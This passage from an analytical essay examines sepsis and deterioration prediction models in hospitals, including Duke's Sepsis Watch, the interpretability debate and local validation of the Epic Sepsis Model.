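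Under this argument, a hospital can use an opaque model only for the exact task on which someone has validated it, and the testing must include prospective trials that compare it with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients. The argument also depends on the opaque model being more accurate. In Duke's own comparison, logistic regression did almost as well as the MGP-RNN at one alert an hour, so choosing the simpler model would have sacrificed very little performance at that volume.

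A well-known pneumonia case shows why a model's exact task matters. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had sent such patients to intensive care, where they did well. People who want inspectable models cite this as a near miss. Defenders of accuracy reply that the model was right about the risk of death under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go home. That seems correct, but someone still has to notice that these are different questions before a patient is harmed.

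### How far the laboratory comparison holds

Alerts are like laboratory tests in that doctors at the bedside rely on numbers produced by methods they can't follow. The comparison is much weaker when it comes to everything that makes laboratory numbers reliable.

The amount of lactate in a blood sample has a true value, so a laboratory can check its analyser with a control sample of known concentration. American rules generally require such checks. A hospital can't check a sepsis risk score of 60% this way, because it has no patient whose true risk is known. It can only compare scores with later diagnoses across many patients, using one of several differing definitions of sepsis.

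The chemistry of a lactate test is also the same in every hospital, whatever the doctor's reason for ordering it, whereas the Sepsis Watch score depends on what doctors order. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu et al., 2020) quotes an emergency physician for whom a call from Sepsis Watch seemed to follow within the hour after every order for blood cultures, although the order meant only that infection was one possibility. If doctors at a hospital start ordering cultures more freely, the scores will change even if the mix of patients stays the same.

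When a laboratory result looks wrong, the doctor can phone the laboratory, where a specialist may find that the sample was damaged or stood too long. A nurse who sees a strange sepsis score has no equivalent specialist to call, because even the developers can't trace how the model produced the score.

A score also draws on information the doctor already has. Suppose a doctor sees a high lactate and puts the risk of sepsis at 20%, then hears that Sepsis Watch has flagged the patient and raises the estimate to 40%. If the lactate was the main reason for the flag, the doctor has counted the same test twice. The doctor might notice the error if told which inputs mattered, but would not notice it from the system's sensitivity and PPV.

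A prescription drug is probably a better comparison, since its manufacturer may not know why it works. But regulators usually want randomised trials before they approve a drug, and Sepsis Watch had none. Sendak and colleagues report that the team worked with regulatory officials to ensure the system qualified as decision support rather than as a diagnostic medical device. Duke itself therefore had to provide most of the checks that outside bodies impose on laboratories and drug companies.

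### From a score to a phone call

Sepsis Watch went live at noon on 5 November 2018 in an emergency department with about 200 visits a day. Much of the software tracks treatment rather than detecting sepsis, because staff often missed the later steps of sepsis treatment.

Once an hour, the software's deep-learning model scores every adult patient's chance of meeting Duke's sepsis criteria within the next four hours. Every five minutes, a separate set of fixed rules identifies patients who already meet those criteria. The nurse's tablet shows a black card for patients who meet the criteria, red for those who score above 60%, orange for medium risk and yellow for low risk.

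A rapid response nurse, usually elsewhere in the hospital, watches the tablet alongside other duties and hands it over at the end of a 12-hour shift. In the original workflow, the nurse could not diagnose sepsis or start treatment, and phoned the emergency physician about every red or black card. If the physician decided the patient did not need sepsis treatment, the nurse moved the card to a list of screened patients. If the physician agreed that treatment was needed, the card went to a treatment list and, as Duke Health describes, timers started for the steps due within three and six hours. The nurse followed up on any steps that were late.

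At the 60% threshold the PPV was 20%, so four out of five red cards were for patients who did not develop sepsis. The model was therefore badly calibrated for these patients, and a physician who took the score literally would have overestimated the risk about threefold. When nurses phoned, they gave the risk category rather than the score, which probably helped prevent this mistake.

Duke set the threshold during a three-month silent period, when the system ran on live data before launch. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. The actual number was much lower. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and about 7 were at high risk.

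Fixed rules that anyone could check flagged about two-thirds of the patients the nurse had to call about, unless many patients were in both groups. If a fifth of the red cards were correct, the deep-learning model gave early warning of one or two cases a day. Even a large benefit from Sepsis Watch as a whole would therefore be weak evidence that the opaque model itself helped.

### The Model Facts sheet and the people in charge

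Duke's main substitute for an explanation was a one-page sheet called "Model Facts", based on medicine labels. The idea came from a different project, described by Sendak, Gao and colleagues, in which developers built a model that predicted deaths in hospital. They meant it to prompt early conversations about palliative care. During planning, someone asked whether staff could also use it to decide who should go to intensive care. Nobody had tested it for that, and the danger was not immediately obvious.

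The sheet for the sepsis model gives its purpose, its inputs and its performance on past patients. It tells hospitals to test the model prospectively on local data before using it, as Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, later set out to do for the emergency departments of Summa Health. The warnings are direct:

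- Staff should not use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because the developers did not train or test it there.
- The developers trained it to find the first episode of sepsis in a stay, so its accuracy for later episodes is uncertain.
- It gives no reasons for a high score, and staff must weigh the score against other clinical information.
- It is not a diagnostic test, and staff should not use it to decide on treatment.

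The sheet also has stop conditions. A hospital should discontinue the model if clinical staff raise concerns about how colleagues are using it, or if its performance deteriorates because the data or the patients have changed. These conditions are sensible, but the sheet sets no threshold for either. A fall in PPV from 20% to 15% might or might not count as deterioration, and people who had spent years on the project could easily decide that it didn't. In the version Sendak, Elish and colleagues published, the entry for prospective performance was still "TBD".

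Sendak, Gao and colleagues said the label still needed rigorous testing and that a hospital committee should approve both the model and its label, much as existing committees oversee medicines. They also pointed out that AUROC, the measure developers quote most, gives no practical guidance to a nurse or doctor who has just received an alert.

Several groups were responsible for the system once it was running. An external data safety monitoring board, which included senior clinical researchers and the chief nursing officer, oversaw its safety and effectiveness. When the clinical team registered its study, it set improvement targets and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. A governance committee of emergency nurses and doctors, hospital physicians, and technology and innovation staff met every month. It reviewed individual cases where diagnosis or treatment had failed, heard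 complaints from frontline staff, and approved changes. It also received weekly reports on how many patients the system flagged and how quickly they were treated.

The developers stayed responsible for the software under the motto "You build it, you own it". A 55-inch screen in their office showed the live application beside summaries of the model's output. Another monitoring page tracked daily and weekly counts and averages of the model's inputs and outputs. These averages would quickly reveal a broken data feed, for instance if every lactate result disappeared overnight, but they might hardly move if the model started to miss a particular kind of patient.

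All this took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and clinical fellows. A hospital that bought a similar model but skipped this work could not cite Duke's example as support, because the case for doing without explanations depends on the other safeguards.

### How nurses came to supply the reasons

Doctors still wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient. Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response nurses, said of these questions in the *WIRED* article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

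The nurses solved this by reading the patient's chart before calling, a step nobody had designed. They checked why the patient had come in, past illnesses, blood results, drugs and especially the emergency staff's notes, then opened the call with a detail that showed they had read the chart. In Sarro's words, they gathered information "to arm ourselves for that phone call".

Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019. The nurses liked the system and thought it more accurate than NEWS. The physicians trusted it less. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them, and said that many false alerts were for lung disease. Others said that emergency physicians already think about sepsis constantly, and that the system would be more useful to junior doctors or in hospitals with fewer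 resources. All 15 participants were volunteers and four had helped to design the programme, so their views are probably skewed in its favour.

The difference in rank made the calls harder, because nurses were phoning senior doctors they had never met to suggest a diagnosis for patients they had not seen. Hao, in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, quotes one nurse's reaction to the plan: "Are you kidding me?" Some physicians worried about being sued if they declined to treat a flagged patient who later became septic. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call the nurses' response "repair work", meaning the effort of mending working relationships disrupted by a new technology. Nurses learned to avoid calling around shift changes, asked whether it was a good moment, and grouped several patients into one call. Hao reports that they settled on one call a day.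 If so, much of the advantage of an hourly score was lost, because a patient flagged just after one call might wait until the next day's.

Some staff came up with their own explanations of how the system worked. According to the *WIRED* article, one nurse believed that it searched the records for keywords, which it does not. One doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, found this more concerning than he had expected, and his team changed its training and documentation. This is some evidence against the idea that staff can treat an unexplained score as a number with a known error rate. At least a few will guess how the score was produced, and may trust it too much or too little as a result.

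Sendak, Elish and colleagues partly agree with their critics. They concluded from their own experience that a model's output does not need an explanation but a clinical decision does, and that turning an output into a decision takes significant work, most of which was done by nurses at Duke.

The chart review can be a safeguard, because a nurse who finds an obvious innocent cause for a high score can say so. But what the nurse finds in the chart may not be what produced the score. A nurse who reads the chart to defend an alert may also give more weight to evidence that supports it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of the model would help clinicians justify their decisions.

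The need for reasons also delays care for the patients who would benefit most from an early warning. If the model detects sepsis before visible signs appear, the chart contains little that a nurse could use to persuade a physician. Sandhu and colleagues found that nurses sometimes waited for more information to reach the record before calling about a high-risk patient. Physicians were also reluctant to trust an alert about someone who looked stable. In such cases the hospital doesn't act on the early warning until the ordinary evidence appears.

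Leaving the decision with the physician limits the harm a wrong score can do. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. Duke's arrangement is more defensible because physicians make the decision. The nurses deferred to them, and one said that if a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis, "I don't disagree with them". This deference protects patients from unnecessary treatment, but it also means that a busy doctor can refuse to act on a correct alert.

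After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call when emergency staff had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment. It also made the graphs of each patient's score over time less prominent.

### What happened to the patients

The best-known result concerns compliance with SEP-1, a federal quality measure that requires a bundle of treatment steps, including blood cultures, a lactate test and broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours. A hospital gets credit for a patient only if staff complete every required step. *Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary figures in which compliance at Duke rose from 31% between January 2017 and September 2018 to 64% between October 2018 and March 2020.

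That is a big improvement, but no one can tell from the figures how much of it came from the model. Nurses had recent training in sepsis, phoned about each case and chased late antibiotics, all of which could have raised compliance without any prediction. Physicians said they had become more vigilant, and one described imagining the Sepsis Watch nurses looking down from upstairs. According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the reminder calls, rather than the alerts, had improved care. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, was also moving towards publishing each hospital's compliance, which gave Duke another reason to improve.

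It is also unclear how much compliance helps patients. According to CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths*, a 2025 systematic review in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* found 17 studies of SEP-1 and deaths, all observational and none at low risk of bias. Of the 12 that examined whether patients were less likely to die when their care complied, five found a significant benefit in at least one group and seven found none. The reviewers found no high- or moderate-quality evidence that compliance lowers mortality, though they thought it might help some patients, such as those in septic shock.

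Complying with the bundle can appear to save lives even when it does nothing, because straightforward cases are easier to treat on schedule and less likely to be fatal. The invented figures below are for a bundle that has no effect.

| Type of case | Patients | Risk of death | Compliant care | Deaths with compliant care | Other care | Deaths with other care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 100 | 5% | 80 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
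| Complicated | 100 | 20% | 40 | 8 | 60 | 12 |
| All | 200 | 12.5% | 120 | 12 (10%) | 80 | 13 (16%) |

A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that compliance cut deaths from 16% to 10%. Something similar seems to happen in real hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Another study questions SEP-1 bundle* describes a study of 590 adults with sepsis at four academic hospitals, 56.8% of whom received compliant care. Compliance looked protective at first. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reports that the association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, many of which they could find only by reading the full records.

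The bundle may also do harm if it leads doctors to give broad-spectrum antibiotics to people who don't need them. This is a particular concern for an alert with a PPV of 20%. Duke planned to measure overtreatment for that reason.

The better test would be whether fewer patients died. Before launch, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built Sepsis Watch, thought the system could save eight lives a month. That looks optimistic. From March to August 2018, 1,377 patients developed sepsis in the emergency department and 122 of them died in hospital, or about 20 a month. Saving eight a month would mean preventing 40% of those deaths, unless many of the patients saved had developed sepsis elsewhere in the hospital. Hao reports that managers and clinicians credited the system with a dramatic fall in sepsis deaths, but describes the evidence as anecdotal.

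Duke University's registered study, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, is listed as completed with 32,003 patients. All of them received Sepsis Watch, so the only comparison is with earlier patients. The team had considered randomising but feared that the few trained nurses would apply what they had learned to the control patients. It chose treatment compliance as the primary outcome and deaths as a secondary one.

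If sepsis was as common as in the six months described above, about 2,100 of the 32,003 patients developed it, or about 1,100 counting only cases that began in the emergency department. A before-and-after study would need roughly 3,700 septic patients in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall in deaths of a fifth, from 8.9% to 7.1%. Duke's study could therefore easily miss a worthwhile benefit. Like other before-and-after comparisons, it also can't easily separate the effect of the alerts from that of other changes over the same period.

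Hao wrote that the results would come out in 2021. No peer-reviewed paper on the study's patient outcomes appears to have followed. Duke had already extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019.

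## The view that staff should be able to inspect the model

Other researchers think a hospital should not use opaque scores when it could use a model that its staff can read. The best-known argument for this is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, a computer scientist at the university that built Sepsis Watch, objects to using opaque models for decisions that can seriously harm people, and to building a second model to explain the first. For such decisions, Rudin wants models that are simple enough to understand without a separate explanation, as NEWS is.

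### Why an added explanation can be wrong

An explanation of an opaque model is usually a separate, simpler model that imitates it. As Rudin points out, the imitation can't be perfect, because if people could understand an exact copy, they wouldn't need the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation tool that imitates a deterioration model can agree with it on most readings and still explain none of its alerts. If the model flags 3% of readings, an imitation that never flags any will agree with it 97% of the time. A hospital offered such a tool should therefore ask how well it matches the model on the readings the model flags.

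An imitation may also reach the same score using different variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it may not use race, since age and criminal history both correlate with race and could produce a similar pattern. A hospital could make the same mistake if an explanation attributed a high sepsis score to a raised lactate when the score mainly reflected the doctor's decision to order the test. A nurse who then saw a normal repeat result might wrongly conclude that the reason for the alert had gone.

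Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows heat maps of the parts of a photograph that a network relied on. The map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". A list of the vital signs behind an alert has the same weakness, because it shows what the model used but not how. Rough explanations could still be useful despite these arguments, and researchers have tested whether they help clinicians catch wrong alerts.

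### The asthma rule

The pneumonia case, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, dates from the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. They noticed the asthma pattern because one of the models produced readable rules.

These patients did well partly because they received intensive care. Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tended to seek help sooner.

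The researchers also had a neural network, which had probably learned the same thing, and they decided not to use it on patients. They could perhaps have removed the asthma effect, but they could not know what other such patterns the network contained. They preferred logistic regression. It was less accurate and had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

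Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later tried to get both accuracy and readability from a generalised additive model, which has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(breathing rate) + … + fₖ(asthma)

Here p is the predicted risk of death and b is a constant. Each f is a curve that the model learns from the data and that anyone can plot. For a yes-or-no fact such as asthma, f has just two values. Suppose a patient's other characteristics give a 10% risk and the asthma term is −0.7 (both figures are invented). The term halves the odds, so the predicted risk falls to about 5%. Setting the term to zero brings it back to 10%.

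On the old pneumonia data, this model was as accurate as the best neural networks of the 1990s, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The fear about hidden patterns also proved justified, as a history of chest pain and a history of heart disease were among the other factors that appeared to protect patients, according to *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022).

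Caruana accepts that the asthma prediction was accurate under usual care, and thinks an insurer could use the model unrepaired. Somebody has to repair it before a hospital uses it for treatment decisions, but noticing the problem isn't enough to work out the right value for the asthma term. Setting the term to zero would treat asthma as harmless, while doctors think it is dangerous, and researchers can't ethically withhold treatment to find out how dangerous. An obstructed airway also appeared to lower risk, so correcting the asthma term could still leave part of the same error in the model.

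Early warning systems face the same problem. If doctors always act quickly on a certain blood result, few patients with that result will deteriorate, and a model may learn to associate it with low risk.

### What a nurse can do with an inspectable score

The researchers who found the asthma rule had plenty of time. A rapid response nurse would instead use an inspectable score mostly to decide how much to trust it for one patient.

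A nurse can correct a NEWS score by hand when a reading is wrong, but nobody can do this with a recurrent network's score. The surgical patient had 11 NEWS points at 7 pm. If the nurse suspects that the blood pressure cuff was the wrong size, changes it and gets 112 instead of 96, the score drops by 2 points to 9. That still requires an emergency assessment, so the nurse knows at once that the faulty reading made no difference to the response. Had the score been 7, the same correction would have lowered it to 5, which calls for an urgent assessment but not the emergency team.

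It is also useful to know what a score leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, although they are supposed to consider its seriousness separately. NEWS leaves out urine output, so a nurse who finds that a patient has passed almost no urine since noon can treat this as extra evidence, but an opaque model with dozens of inputs may already have counted it.

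Errors are also easier to find in a short score. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain a mistake. At the same rate, about 7% of NEWS charts, which have seven entries each, would contain a mistake, and the nurse could find it by rereading the chart. Hospital models take most of their data electronically, so the difference in practice is probably smaller.

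Some readable models take too long to read at the bedside. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once. A hospital committee could study an additive model with 50 curves over several weeks and find its asthma rules, but a nurse couldn't work through it during a phone call. Inspection by a committee may prevent more harm than inspection by bedside staff, because one bad rule affects every patient it applies to. Staff who can question a score can also persuade themselves to ignore a correct alert. American device law nonetheless gives weight to whether clinicians themselves can review the basis for a recommendation.

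### How much accuracy a hospital gives up

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, such as tables of vital signs and blood tests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could fix.

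Early warning systems are a good place to check this claim. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Patients deteriorated, meaning they moved from the ward to intensive care or died on the ward, in 4.6% of stays. The table shows NEWS and two commercial systems, eCART and the Epic Deterioration Index. The researchers chose the commercial systems' moderate thresholds to match the sensitivity of a NEWS total of 5, and their high thresholds to match the specificity of a total of 7. Specificity is the share of readings not followed by deterioration that trigger no alert.

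| | eCART | NEWS | Epic Deterioration Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.895 | 0.829 | 0.808 |
| **Moderate threshold** | | | |
| Patients flagged | 20.3% | 31.8% | 33.5% |
| Deteriorating patients flagged beforehand | 83.8% | 84.2% | 82.0% |
| PPV of a single reading | 17.3% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| Median lead time | 22 hours | 31 hours | 31 hours |
| **High threshold** | | | |
| Patients flagged | 12.9% | 14.2% | 10.5% |
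| Deteriorating patients flagged beforehand | 76.1% | 67.3% | 53.7% |
| PPV of a single reading | 23.3% | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| Median lead time | 11 hours | 8 hours | 1 hour |

(The paper's summary box gives the AUROC of NEWS as 0.831, but that is the figure for NEWS2 in the results. Lead times count a missed patient as zero hours.)

These results give both sides some support. NEWS did better than the Epic index at both thresholds, so a hospital that replaced NEWS with that index could lose both accuracy and transparency. But eCART, which adds together a large number of small decision trees, clearly beat NEWS. At the moderate threshold it flagged 41,540 fewer patients and missed only 66 more deteriorations, which would be a big improvement for a rapid response team short of nurses.

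Edelson and Churpek have patents on eCART, and Edelson owns part of the company that sells it. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from the records, whereas staff could see the Epic index live. If staff prevented some deteriorations by acting on the index, it would look less accurate than it was, although the scores ranked similarly at hospitals with and without mobile alerts. In studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt, the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) also reports fewer inpatient deaths where the index alerted the response team automatically.

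A larger Danish study reached a less favourable conclusion about complex models. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a preprint, compared NEWS with XGBoost, another method based on many decision trees, using records from 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023. The XGBoost model, which also used blood tests, age, sex and medical history, had an AUROC of 0.932 for death within 24 hours, compared with 0.902 for NEWS. The researchers weighted the data to allow for treatments that had changed patients' risk, the problem behind the asthma rule.

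They judged the models mainly by net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

net benefit = (true alerts − w × false alerts) / number of patients, where w = t / (1 − t)

The threshold t is the predicted risk at which staff would want an alert. At a threshold of 5%, w is 1/19, so staff would accept 19 false alerts to catch one death.

The final version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* and covers 2,080,765 encounters. Yesil (2026) gives its main results in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*. XGBoost correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS, or about five more per hospital per year. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with NEWS totals of 0 to 4 and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with totals of 7 or more.

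The larger gain is for patients whom a critical-care team should already be assessing under the NEWS rules. A complex model might help the team decide which of these patients to see first, but it would do little to help find patients nobody is worried about.

The Danish result doesn't cancel out the Yale result, however. With the moderate threshold and w at 1/19, the net benefit formula gives eCART an advantage over NEWS of about 58 per 10,000 stays in the Yale data. The choice of outcome to measure probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Few patients die within 24 hours of a reading, which limits how much any model can add, and the Yale study also counted moves to intensive care. These moves are more useful for judging a response team's alerts, though they depend partly on doctors' decisions and free beds.

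### Simple models and trends over time

NEWS may also be the wrong choice to represent inspectable models. It performs well among early warning scores. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* cites an evaluation in which NEWS2 matched or beat 36 other scores in 120 of 123 patient groups. But NEWS ignores blood tests and earlier readings. Shah (2021) objects that simple scores can't capture how trends in different variables interact, and notes that recurrent networks were designed for data that change over time.

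Part of this objection applies only to NEWS. Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead partly to its trend variables and extra inputs, such as the highest breathing rate and lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours. An inspectable model can include these too. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) used Cox regression, a weighted-sum method, at a hospital in Wigan, England. For each vital sign, they included the current value, the minimum and maximum over the past 12 hours, and the change over that period. The model can therefore distinguish a pulse of 118 that has risen from 80 (+38) from one that has fallen from 140 (−22).

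At its highest alert level, the Wigan model had a PPV of 60%, compared with 16% for NEWS2 totals of 7 or more. The test period included fewer than 100 patients who deteriorated, and the team had chosen the threshold to maximise PPV, so the gap is likely to be smaller at other hospitals. XGBoost and random forests did worse than NEWS2 in Wigan, which is hard to reconcile with the Danish results. Data preparation may matter as much as the type of model.

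Simple models have more trouble with interactions between variables. A falling blood pressure is more worrying when the pulse is rising, but a plain weighted sum adds the two effects separately. Developers can add a term for that pair if they think of it. But with 34 variables and four summaries of each, there are 9,180 possible pairs, and a model with thousands of terms would no longer be readable. A recurrent network can learn such combinations without anyone listing them.

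None of these comparisons tested a recurrent network. The complex models at Yale and in Denmark used decision trees, which use past data only through the summaries their developers supply. The study of DeepCARS, the South Korean deep-learning system, found a large advantage over NEWS but doesn't show whether a simple model with trend variables would have done as well.

Duke's comparison of sepsis models is the most direct evidence, because it tested Cox regression and the MGP-RNN on the same hospital's records. At three alerts an hour, Cox regression would have missed about another 5% of sepsis cases, which is enough to matter if earlier warnings save lives.

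Rudin's claim is also weaker for free text, which does not come divided into meaningful variables. In a British emergency department, Watson (2024) found an average precision (the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity) of 0.92 for models that read triage notes, compared with 0.75 for tree-based models and 0.12 for NEWS. But triage notes record what a nurse already thinks of the patient, so some of this advantage may come from repeating the nurse's judgement.

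### Complexity and secrecy

According to Rudin, people may be unable to inspect a model because it is too complicated to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS is secret, but its documentation suggests that it would be fairly easy to understand if the company published it. Sepsis Watch is opaque because it is complex, and disclosure would not change that.

Secrecy can hide serious errors even when a good public alternative exists. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Google replaced the American government's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin reports that the model rated the air as good when other models showed it was dangerous, and that outsiders never learned why.

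The Epic Deterioration Index raises a similar concern. Epic's records systems covered 48% of American acute hospital beds in 2022, but Edelson and colleagues could find no published, peer-reviewed study of how the company developed and validated the index. They also knew of no earlier public table showing its performance at every threshold. Epic could end this kind of opacity by publishing the inputs, the formula and such a table. Even if the formula were too complicated to follow, hospitals would know what data it used and how often it was wrong.

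Companies have a financial reason to refuse inspection, since a hospital could copy a published formula without paying for it. Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an inspectable model performs equally well, and paying developers a lump sum for models they release to the public. Rudin accepts that applying such a ban too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

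A milder proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate inspectable models are at the same task. Hospitals could write this requirement into their purchasing contracts now. For a fair comparison, the inspectable model would need the same inputs, including trends, and both models should be compared at the number of alerts that the hospital's own response team can answer.

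## The view that each hospital must test the alert first

People who hold the third view think each hospital must test an alert for itself before any nurse or doctor acts on it. They think a hospital cannot use an explanation, or accuracy figures published elsewhere, to determine whether the alert is safe for its own patients.

Their strongest example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals installed. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, and the second combines many small decision trees. Neither is a deep-learning model, but what went wrong with the Epic model could happen with any type of model.

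### What Michigan found in 2021

Epic developed the first version on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUROC in that test as 0.63.

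With the threshold at 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Of those 843, 660 got timely antibiotics anyway, so many of the correct alerts would have given staff no new information. That leaves 183 patients whom an alert might have helped, or one for every 38 flagged.

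Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before launch. It said the low threshold they used would suit "a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net", while doctors and ward nurses would need a higher one. It also pointed out that the model would probably have found those 183 patients.

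A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the model would have missed more cases than the 67% it did miss. It also could not have improved the AUROC. Epic concedes much of the third view in its reply when it says that each health system must set its own thresholds, because a hospital can't do that without local data.

Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. The company had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, while Michigan used definitions closer to the federal ones. Dutta and colleagues cite another study that also used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83. The model's measured performance depends on the hospital as well as the definition. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more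 sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

### Predictions made after the doctor has acted

Epic also told TechTarget that the model could identify sepsis up to four hours before clinicians did. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting it. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They counted the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one such order before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

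The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, and then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The excellent-looking result in the first row counts high scores in patients who already had sepsis as successes. The second row is the usual test, but it still includes scores from after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which were one of the model's inputs. In the third row, the model did no better than chance.

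Part of the drop between the second and third rows occurs because predicting earlier means working with less data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell by 0.15, so the use of clinicians' orders may explain only the remaining 0.06.

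Inspecting the model might have caught this fault, since anyone who saw antibiotics among the inputs could have guessed that the score would reflect decisions doctors had already made. But only a test on patients could show how accurate the score would be without that information. Epic responded, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and reported benefits for patients. Such benefits are possible even with a poor AUROC, for instance if alerts restart stalled treatment.

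Even a score from before the official onset of sepsis may come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models are trained to predict. People answering a survey about sepsis probably suspect it sooner than a busy doctor would, but a model that gives three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 could still alert staff after a good clinician would have started treatment.

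### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Retraining strengthens the case for local tests, because each hospital that retrains the model ends up with a slightly different one.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. For a fair comparison, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

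| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and it lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. But the right threshold varied widely between sites, and was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alerts with Michigan's.

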